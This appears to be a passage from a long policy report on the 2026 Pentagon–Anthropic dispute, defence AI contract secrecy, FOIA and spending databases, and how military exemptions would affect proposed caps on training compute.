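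The courts also saw the facts differently. The best-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, happened because the agency was using the commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. This makes the case weaker evidence about Claude Gov. Lin's reading of the motive seems more persuasive, since Michael's memorandum lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk. The appeals court is more convincing on the contract, because a refusal to accept an essential term would justify ending the relationship even if Anthropic had never spoken to a reporter.

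In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting on their own behalf. Unlike most lobbying, these briefs are public and state a position, though they evidently did not persuade the majority.

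### The reversal in August and the NSA's exemption

In mid-July, with the second designation still in force, the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors. It told them to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could disregard the letter for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

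According to the same report, the NSA, a Pentagon agency, had an exemption and could still use Anthropic's products. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, and one former official said stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

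A government can reasonably distrust a supplier and still make an exception where it has no good substitute. But this exception was for some of the military's most sensitive work, which makes it hard to believe that officials really feared sabotage. The ban seems to have been strict only where the Pentagon had alternatives.

Elsewhere the Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported on September 10 that the department had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic. The next day, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described plans to move the rest within weeks.

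On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however. The request was still pending in November.

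For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and contractors' other uses of Claude. Contractors may find that distinction hard to rely on. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many contractors do stop, they will partly bring about the boycott that Lin struck down.

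The technology industry also worries that other companies could be treated the same way. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so its assessment is not neutral, but the concern is fair. A supplier negotiating a usage policy now has to consider that the Pentagon may treat a refusal as a security risk.

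### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work on February 27, the day of the ban. It has published excerpts of the agreement, and some contract records have since become public. The terms let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but they address both of Anthropic's concerns. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause in early March that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and keep its security-cleared staff involved.

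Much less is known about the other two agreements, with xAI and Google. According to news reports in February, xAI accepted all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems. The reports did not mention any special limits. Reports in April described a similar permission in Google's classified agreement. According to those reports, the agreement also says that the parties do not intend Google's AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and it denies Google any veto over lawful operations.

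| Company | Lawful use | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer) | With two exceptions | Banned for lethal warfare | Mass surveillance banned |
| OpenAI (published excerpts) | All lawful purposes | Barred where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control | Intentional domestic surveillance barred |
| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | Mass surveillance not intended without such oversight |
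| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | No special limit reported | No special limit reported |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions differ, though less than the row suggested. Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold even if the Pentagon's policy changed. OpenAI's weapons clause depends on that policy, so it would weaken if the department dropped a requirement for human control. OpenAI's surveillance clause is firmer, but much depends on the word "intentional", because a system built to watch foreigners can incidentally collect a great deal about Americans. In a leaked memorandum to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards described by OpenAI and the Pentagon "safety theater". He wrote it on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer.

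Hegseth's strategy required a particular phrase in January, and nearly the same phrase appeared in OpenAI's agreement the next month. This is close to documented evidence that the Pentagon influenced the companies' terms. There is less public evidence about whether OpenAI resisted the phrase or accepted it willingly.

### The clauses that NSPM-11 requires

In June 2026, Trump's memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, extended this approach to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains the two provisions that matter most for suppliers.

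Agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they rely on. This addresses the fear in Michael's memorandum that a supplier could switch off its model during a war. Anthropic's classified deployments may already have met that standard, since Lin found that the company could not alter or shut down a delivered model. The standard is harder to meet when a model runs on the supplier's own cloud, because the supplier can normally stop or change it. If OpenAI does keep control of its safety systems, the government would presumably have to approve material changes to them.

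The clause also reduces safety, because a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault in a military model could warn the customer but could not withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. The Pentagon would have to decide whether to stop using the model, possibly during an operation that depended on it.

The second provision requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate a contract for convenience, which requires no fault by the supplier, who normally gets paid for work already done. They can also terminate it for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract. This can make the supplier liable for the cost of a replacement and damage its chances of winning other federal work.

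Crowell & Moring reads the provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The timing supports that reading, since Trump signed the memorandum three months after the ban on Anthropic. But the policies cover four broad pillars, from adoption to accountability, so a company can't easily tell which conduct would count or how many times it would have to occur. An agency could try to count public criticism. Lin's ruling suggests that would be unconstitutional retaliation, and the D.C. Circuit did not contradict this, because it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term.

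The memorandum's waivers let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop, and they could cover cases like the NSA's use of Mythos. They also make a supplier's bargaining position depend on how much an agency needs it, so a company with a unique model could insist on its usage policy when a smaller competitor could not.

The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials until October 3, 2026, to update their procurement processes so that agencies can get new models quickly. Standard versions of the clauses may well appear in those updates. Until then, each agency and supplier would have to agree on the wording themselves.

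### What Congress has done

Congress wrote both of the statutes that Hegseth used, and the conditions in them are still the main legal limits on excluding a supplier. Under section 3252, the Secretary must

- consult procurement officials;
- find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive would do;
- explain the risk and the reasons to congressional committees.

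Hegseth wrote to the committees about Anthropic, but Lin found that his letters did not describe any less intrusive measure he had considered. The 2018 act has similar conditions and normally requires notifying the supplier first, except in urgent cases. Anthropic's petition for rehearing depends partly on that requirement.

Congress can also exclude suppliers through legislation. The 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from its systems. Legislation is slower than a designation, but its text is public and members of Congress vote on it.

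Congress has not enacted a rule on whether suppliers may restrict lawful military uses. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would put limits on autonomous killing and domestic mass surveillance into law and keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. If Congress made those uses illegal, a contract for "any lawful use" would not permit them, and a company's own policy on them would matter little. Having Congress set the limits would also meet the Pentagon's objection that unelected executives should not set them.

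The House and Senate versions of the 2027 NDAA deal more with how the Pentagon buys than with what it may do. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House generally friendlier to industry:

- The House version would limit which special contract clauses apply to commercial products and speed up earlier reforms of commercial buying.
- The Senate version would test the use of specialist advisers on commercial purchases, and restrict a central office that helps decide what counts as commercial until the Pentagon strengthens its guidance.
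- Both versions would make "government purpose rights" the default in their provisions on repairing equipment. Such rights generally let the government use a supplier's technical data for its own purposes, including by sharing it with other contractors.

The House limit on special clauses could affect AI contracts, because an any-lawful-use term is a special demand on a commercial product. But the limit would probably not remove the term, since it covers certain standard procurement clauses and the Pentagon could still negotiate the language separately. None of these provisions would stop the Secretary from designating another supplier a risk after a failed negotiation. The provisions described here are from the July versions, and the final text that negotiators released in December could differ.

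Congress's ability to find out about such negotiations is also in dispute. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered all federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House immediately of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. Crowell & Moring notes that they must also withhold communications from Congress if the White House or the contracting agency decides that executive privilege protects them. The administration could now use the order to keep a committee from learning what an AI company had asked of the Pentagon, or what the Pentagon had demanded in return, even if the company was willing to talk.

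## What the public cannot see in defence AI contracts

The Pentagon announced its 2025 agreement with OpenAI in its daily list of new awards (Kundu, *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*). The public learned little about the agreement's terms until 2026, when OpenAI published excerpts of an updated version and a news organisation sued for the rest. Some of the missing information is classified, but much of it is unavailable for administrative reasons, such as the type of agreement the Pentagon chose and the database that records the payments.

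### An agreement outside the usual rules

OpenAI's deal is an other transaction agreement (OTA), so most federal contracting rules don't apply to it. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research at the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and later extended them to the rest of the Pentagon and to prototypes and production. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the two sides negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper". If the Pentagon chose a company competitively and the company's prototype works, the Pentagon can give it the production work without a new competition.

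This suits AI laboratories, which may not want to set up a special accounting system for one customer or risk losing rights to their software. An OTA can also be faster. Space Force officials told GAO that using one cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five months.

The disadvantage of OTAs is that officials have to write in protections that a standard contract would include automatically. GAO warned of reduced accountability and transparency, and Pentagon officials seem to agree up to a point. GAO examined 18 weapons programmes that used OTAs for prototypes, and ten of them planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said standard contracts let them see more of a company's costs and make overpaying less likely.

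OTAs also make it harder for outsiders to work out the terms. The government rarely publishes a whole defence contract, but the standard clauses are public, so someone who knows which clauses apply knows many of its terms. An OTA can have terms unique to it, which outsiders can learn only by reading the agreement.

The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through other transaction agreements (OTAs) for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025, Secretary Hegseth made OTAs the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition track, so the Pentagon will probably buy much of its AI this way.

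### The spending databases

USAspending.gov is the government's official public spending record, but for years the law behind it did not require agencies to report OTAs. GAO found that more than $40 billion in OTAs across the government were missing from the site. For the Pentagon alone, GAO put the missing amount at $77.5 billion for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, according to *Goodlander-Backed Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Corruption*, from the Office of Rep. Maggie Goodlander.

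GAO drew the totals in its 2025 report from the Federal Procurement Data System, an older database that did include OTAs and that anyone could search, so "secret spending", as Goodlander, a New Hampshire Democrat, calls this, is too strong. But the database's website began redirecting visitors to another government site in late February 2026, and they now need an account to see the records, according to the journalist Jack Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

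Poulson's main example is a $3.5 million contract for OpenAI to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. It was worth 75 per cent more than the $2 million the Pentagon had committed under its well-known $200 million agreement, but almost nobody had written about it. The contract was active on March 2, when OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict that statement. But the same officer has usually led both Cyber Command and the NSA, so anyone judging OpenAI's assurance would have wanted to know about the contract.

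Congress has since dealt with part of the problem. On September 11, 2026, Trump signed the Stop Secret Spending Act, which extends the disclosure requirements to OTAs (*President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials*, 2026). The House bill, as Goodlander's office described it, requires the Treasury to ensure that OTA data reach USAspending.gov automatically and to report every year on how much award spending is still missing from the site and why. Inspectors general at certain agencies must check the data's quality periodically for ten years.

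The public may have to wait for the results, because the Senate bill would give the government three years to set up a central view of OTAs, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*, a summary of the bill at an earlier stage. The Act also covers only spending, so it would show what the Pentagon paid OpenAI but not what the company agreed to let the military do.

More reporting will help only if the data are accurate. In its report to Congress for fiscal year 2023, the Pentagon listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of OTA prototypes. GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and that most of the others were themselves OTAs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of their data request.

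### Consortia, cloud firms and integrators

Spending records do not always name the company doing the work. About half of the Pentagon's spending on prototype OTAs from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies and universities that a management organisation runs for a fee. One such organisation, Advanced Technology International, is recorded as the recipient of $15.5 billion, most of which it passed on to members. New database fields let officials name the members. GAO found that 84 per cent of the records it checked from 2023 and 2024 named them correctly, while the rest named the management organisation. When the Pentagon adds projects by modifying one large agreement, the database copies the original entry and officials can't enter the new names.

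AI laboratories also supply the military through cloud companies and through integrators, which combine other firms' products into a working system. The Pentagon's Maven system analyses imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess. Poulson reports that it runs on Palantir's software and that Anthropic supplied the language model support for it during the war with Iran. Records of the Pentagon's payments to Palantir would not show how much of the money reached Anthropic or what Anthropic's model did.

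Contractors report some subcontracts, but the standard reporting clause covers only subcontractors that deal directly with the main contractor, and it leaves out general supply agreements that serve several contracts. A cloud company's licence for a language model could easily count as one of those agreements. An other transaction agreement (OTA) doesn't have to include the clause.

Existing subcontract records can also be false. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, inserted two invented $1 awards to OpenAI into the official databases and reported the weakness to an inspector general. Both awards were still there when Poulson wrote.

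### Classified terms and missing inventories

The Pentagon can put its requirements for classified work, such as OpenAI's, in an annex that only people with security clearance may read, and it can keep the award out of the public databases. The Stop Secret Spending Act probably won't change that, since classified work is an accepted reason for not posting an award, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The yearly report on missing awards should at least give a total.

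Most federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon does not, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes. This exemption covers the whole department, so it is much broader than the exclusion of national security systems from the budget office's AI rules. A civilian agency, for example, would normally have to list a chatbot like NIPRGPT, which the Air Force provided to staff across the department.

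GAO's auditors found most of the civilian AI projects they studied in public inventories and news reports. To choose Pentagon projects, they had to go through a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities with department officials. GAO has criticised the Small Business Administration for not publishing its first inventory until March 2026, because missing inventories hinder oversight by Congress and the public. The Pentagon is not required to publish an inventory, but the lack of one hinders oversight in the same way.

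The public therefore hears about the use of these systems mostly from officials. When the military got its own version of ChatGPT in August 2026, an official suggested that staff might use it for planning, disaster response and paperwork, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI and Pentagon officials also said in background talks that they didn't want to use the models on the platform, GenAI.mil, for combat. They may well have meant it, but outsiders have no inventory or published contract to check it against.

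### What FOIA allows the Pentagon to withhold

An agency that receives a FOIA request for a defence agreement must release whatever the law's nine exemptions don't cover, including the harmless parts of a document that is otherwise exempt, and the requester can sue if it refuses. Three exemptions matter most for defence AI:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. A judge may inspect the documents in private, but courts usually accept a plausible sworn explanation from the agency.
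- Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential. One such statute covers technical data with military uses that would need a licence for export. Another applies to OTAs, and protects a company's proposal, business plan and confidential technical information for five years after the Pentagon receives them. It does not cover the signed agreement.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Many courts used to ask whether releasing the information would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected that requirement. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when a company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

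These exemptions let an agency answer a request while revealing almost nothing. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a provider of generative AI services. It also reported that the records the laboratory released about the work included whole pages of redactions.

### The OpenAI records

In September 2026, a FOIA lawsuit gave the public its most detailed view so far of the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The news site The Intercept, which sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, obtained more than 400 pages on the agreements. Some later coverage, such as *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026), described the pages as leaked, but the Pentagon released them in the lawsuit.

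The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concerns a clause in P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's agreement. Under the clause, the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined in the document as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The ordinary ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

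An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that, and some days later said it was not the final version. The lawyer promised to send the correct document but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

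The evidence is mixed on whether the released version of P00003 was final. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, nothing in the release was marked as a draft, and a separate document shows that both parties agreed to a version of P00003 on February 6. But OpenAI's denial is specific and would be embarrassing to retract, and agencies do sometimes release the wrong file. The Pentagon's denial is weaker because it would be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks before the next version, signed on February 27, dropped it. That version has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

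The records show that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused. They contain the request but not a reliable copy of the resulting text, which the standard for documented influence also calls for. The request is consistent with Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, which reported in February that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from the models they supplied to GenAI.mil, while OpenAI offered its ordinary ChatGPT with the usual guardrails.

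It is less clear what "minimal" would have meant in practice, because the document doesn't describe the kinds of request the model was supposed to accept. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thought it probably meant few or no safeguards. She may be right, but a military model also has to answer questions about weapons and tactics that a consumer product might reasonably refuse, and a contract could require that without removing every limit.

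The redactions go well beyond this clause. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it withheld descriptions of work added to the agreements after 2025. The government also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 agreement. The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but that means little so far, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

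The released pages show that under all four agreements, the companies give the Pentagon feedback on its strategies for adopting frontier AI, and Google's agreement has it "inform" that strategy. The government may well need the advice. But the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count communications that a federal contract compels as lobbying contacts, so a company can advise the Pentagon on how to buy and use AI without reporting the conversation in its lobbying filings.

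### Two disclosure proposals from June 2026

While the lawsuit was under way, the Pentagon asked Congress for a new power to withhold records. The proposal, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain national security information*, concerns controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but which the government restricts in its handling and release. The Secretary could exempt such information from FOIA after finding in writing that

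- its disclosure would reveal vulnerabilities in defence operations or programmes;
- exploiting those vulnerabilities would probably cause significant disruption or damage;
- the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm to the department.

The written findings would be available to anyone who asked for them. State and local governments that held the information could not release it under their own laws.

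The Pentagon argues that the current rules on this information are a patchwork and that one standard would make decisions simpler and more consistent. The Pentagon also has a practical reason not to classify everything, because only people with security clearance can work with classified material and many software suppliers have few such employees.

The proposal is narrower than a general exemption for unclassified records, but it could cover much of the important information about military AI. If tests showed that a targeting model often mistook ambulances for military trucks, the finding could meet the definition because an enemy could exploit that weakness. The public would also need the finding to judge whether the military should use the model. The balancing test favours withholding information when the interests in secrecy and disclosure are equal.

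The draft may also have a technical flaw. Statutes enacted since 2009 must specifically cite FOIA's third exemption to qualify under it. The draft cites only FOIA as a whole, so a requester could argue that it does not authorise withholding anything.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an amendment to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It would let AI companies agree to delay or limit a dangerous model without breaking antitrust law, provided they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. The notices would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and officials would have no discretion to release them.

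Latta's measure has nothing to do with defence contracts, though press coverage could easily lump the two measures together. A fair argument for it is that companies might not describe a dangerous capability candidly if their notice could become public. But the text would let the government use a notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct. On a plain reading, that would stop the two agencies from passing a warning on to the officials who test models.

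It is unclear whether either measure is in the defence act text that negotiators released in December 2026. Filing an amendment with the House Rules Committee only requests a floor vote, and there is no public sign that Latta's amendment got one. Congress has turned down similar Pentagon requests before.

### What this does to research

Most research on AI rules relies on published documents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses primary legal texts and records the confirmed absence of a rule as a finding. This method is sensible for civilian law, but a study that applied it to the Pentagon could not distinguish a classified rule from no rule, and could make military AI seem less regulated than it is. It could also make military AI seem more regulated than it is, because published policies don't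 show waivers that the department keeps to itself.

Published third-party estimates of training compute would probably also miss a model that an agency trained on its own classified machines, because they depend on what companies and outside observers disclose. Schwab and colleagues used such estimates to decide which countries have a frontier developer. Public databases of AI accidents would miss any failure that stayed on a military network.

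GAO could see the classified list, but it chose its Pentagon cases with officials' help and warned that its sample does not represent federal AI buying as a whole. It also found that the Pentagon was not systematically recording what it had learned from its AI purchases, so some of the information the public lacks may not exist in usable form inside the government either.

### Which secrets are justified

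An enemy who knew which model ran on which network could practise attacking it. Knowing what the model refuses to do, or where it fails, would be even more useful. Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as their prices and unreleased products, and some would stop bidding if rivals could read their proposals. Facts that look harmless individually can also reveal a secret programme when combined.

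These reasons don't apply equally to everything in an agreement. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Information | Harm from early release | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier, the ceiling and the money committed | Usually small, unless the programme's existence is secret | Publish after a short delay |
| General limits on use, such as those on surveillance of Americans | Small | Publish with the agreement |
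| Prices, proposals and technical plans | Mostly commercial | Publish after a few years |
| Test failures and known weaknesses | Large while the system is in use | Give to auditors and Congress now, and to the public after the system retires |

The case for secrecy is weakest for the general limits on use, because the parties already disclose them when it suits them. OpenAI published some of its revised surveillance language on March 2 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026), when it and the Pentagon had not formally signed it (Axios, *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, 2026). If a company can safely publish reassuring clauses, the government can probably also publish the neighbouring ones that define the exceptions.

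### Inspectors general, closed briefings and delayed publication

The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified programmes and question staff, and could check whether a supplier's model performs as the agreement requires. But the office is not fully independent. The Secretary can stop an audit involving sensitive operations or intelligence if necessary to protect national security, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. The reviews under the Stop Secret Spending Act will also be of limited help, because they concern the quality of spending data, not the behaviour of AI systems.

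Closed briefings let members of Congress learn about classified work without informing an enemy. Members can then change the law or withhold money, which an inspector general can't do. But they can't tell voters what they heard, and they depend on the executive branch for accurate information. Congress received the faulty list of 48 production contracts, for example, in a report required by law. Briefings would work better if GAO could check the underlying records first and the committees received the full agreements, including any annexes, instead of a summary. Trump's November 2026 order on contractors' dealings with Congress makes that material harder for the committees to get from the companies.

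Delayed publication is the only one of the three that eventually informs the public. The Pentagon already releases its ordinary contract data to public databases 90 days late to protect operations. A longer delay would suit the terms of AI agreements, because a commercial model is often out of date within a year or two and its technical details become less sensitive as the military replaces it. The delay needs a fixed end, with a new written reason required for any extension. Otherwise it could last indefinitely, just as a report under the FRONTIER Act could be deferred indefinitely if the model never leaves classified networks. The public would still learn about a bad clause too late to affect that agreement, though perhaps in time to affect the next one.

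## What a military exemption would do to a cap on training compute

The United States has no cap on training compute, but researchers have drafted several, and in November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed some kind of brake on frontier AI. How much a military exemption weakened such a cap would depend mostly on how many chips the exemption covered and whether the models trained on those chips stayed inside the military.

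### Which proposals would bind the military

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements. Four set a cap. One would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27, so the loosest caps are a thousand times higher than the strictest.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI much smarter than people would lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has no military exemption. Each government would promise not to conduct training runs above the cap and to stop its country's companies from doing so. A central technical body could authorise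 larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

The treaty's rules for smaller runs would be even harder for a military to accept. Any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the technical body's staff would get supervised access to the training data. The Pentagon would need a Chinese official's signature to train a model with a ten-thousandth of the compute at California's reporting threshold. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but insist on some. They also concede that treating sites differently could look unfair.

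*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes roughly the opposite of an exemption. It suggests monitoring, and possibly limiting, the compute that countries use to develop military AI, while preserving beneficial AI in other fields. The proposal depends on an untested hypothesis that compute is a better indicator of risk in military systems than in AI generally. The hypothesis seems doubtful for weapons, since a drone that picks its own targets can run on a small model.

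OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, not how much compute goes into it. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post omits where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

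Because the agreement would be among labs, it could cover a model OpenAI built for the Pentagon but not one an agency trained itself. The post also describes countries as having a growing security stake in the most capable systems. Governments would probably use the same argument to ask for an exemption.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A military contractor could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at breaking into networks while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text. Someone would also have to run the classified model to check its perplexity.

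Anthropic's own pacing measures are voluntary and don't bind governments or competitors. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the labs, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long wanted risk assessments for "commercially released models". A law with that wording might not cover a model built only for a classified customer, though he was describing past advocacy, not drafting a statute.

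Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says he also backs the three chip measures in the 2027 NDAA. Like other export controls, these measures would not limit training in the United States.

Two diplomatic efforts are further from a cap. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits. The American government did not sign, so the Paris Call places no duty on the Pentagon. Britain wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The British prime minister's office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure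 of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries have not agreed on a text, so its treatment of military AI is undecided.

### How much an exempt cluster could do

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision the draft treaty uses for its count. A cluster of 100,000 chips can therefore perform about 10^20 operations per second, which was the reporting threshold for clusters in Biden's 2023 order. At 40 per cent of that capacity, a training run on the cluster reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

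The table gives the time an exempt cluster would need to reach three possible caps.

| Exempt chips | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |

A small exemption would weaken a high cap only slightly but would defeat a low one. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a military with 1,000 exempt chips could exceed the limit every month.

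The research group Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Exempting one in 2,000 of them, or about 10,000 chips, would be enough for a training run to reach 10^26 operations in 290 days. Newer chips are faster than the H100, which shortens all these times.

Better algorithms would shorten training times further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 32 days of training on 10,000 chips could produce a model as capable as one that originally required 10^26 operations. The draft treaty would restrict research on more efficient training to prevent this. If the military exemption also covered research, classified laboratories could continue that work, and the exemption would allow them to train more capable models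 each year with the same number of chips.

### Why military and civilian projects mix

The same chips can train both commercial and military AI models. Companies that own large clusters already sell to the Pentagon, so an exemption based on purpose would give them a reason to describe more of their work as defence work. An exemption limited to government-owned machines would be harder to abuse, but the Pentagon could still add exempt compute by buying more machines.

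Trained models are even easier to move. A model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive. If a military trained a model above the cap and a company later got a copy, the company would benefit from a training run it was barred from doing itself. Under the draft treaty, it could also train that model further, up to whatever limit applied to later training.

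The company might not need the weights. If it used an exempt model trained with 10^26 operations to teach a new one, the saving that Pistillo and Villalobos estimated could let it produce a similar model with 10^25 operations, without breaking the cap. To prevent this, a treaty would have to control the exempt programme's outputs as well as its inputs.

The people who know how to train frontier models also move between employers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and think perhaps a few hundred people are critical. If a cap stopped civilian frontier training, many of those people would have good reason to join the only programme still allowed to do it.

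Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI that matches people in every domain, and suggests an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. Applications can be separated, since a targeting system and a tutoring system look quite different. But a compute cap controls training, and a general-purpose training run is much harder to classify as military or civilian because it could produce both systems.

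### What inspectors could verify
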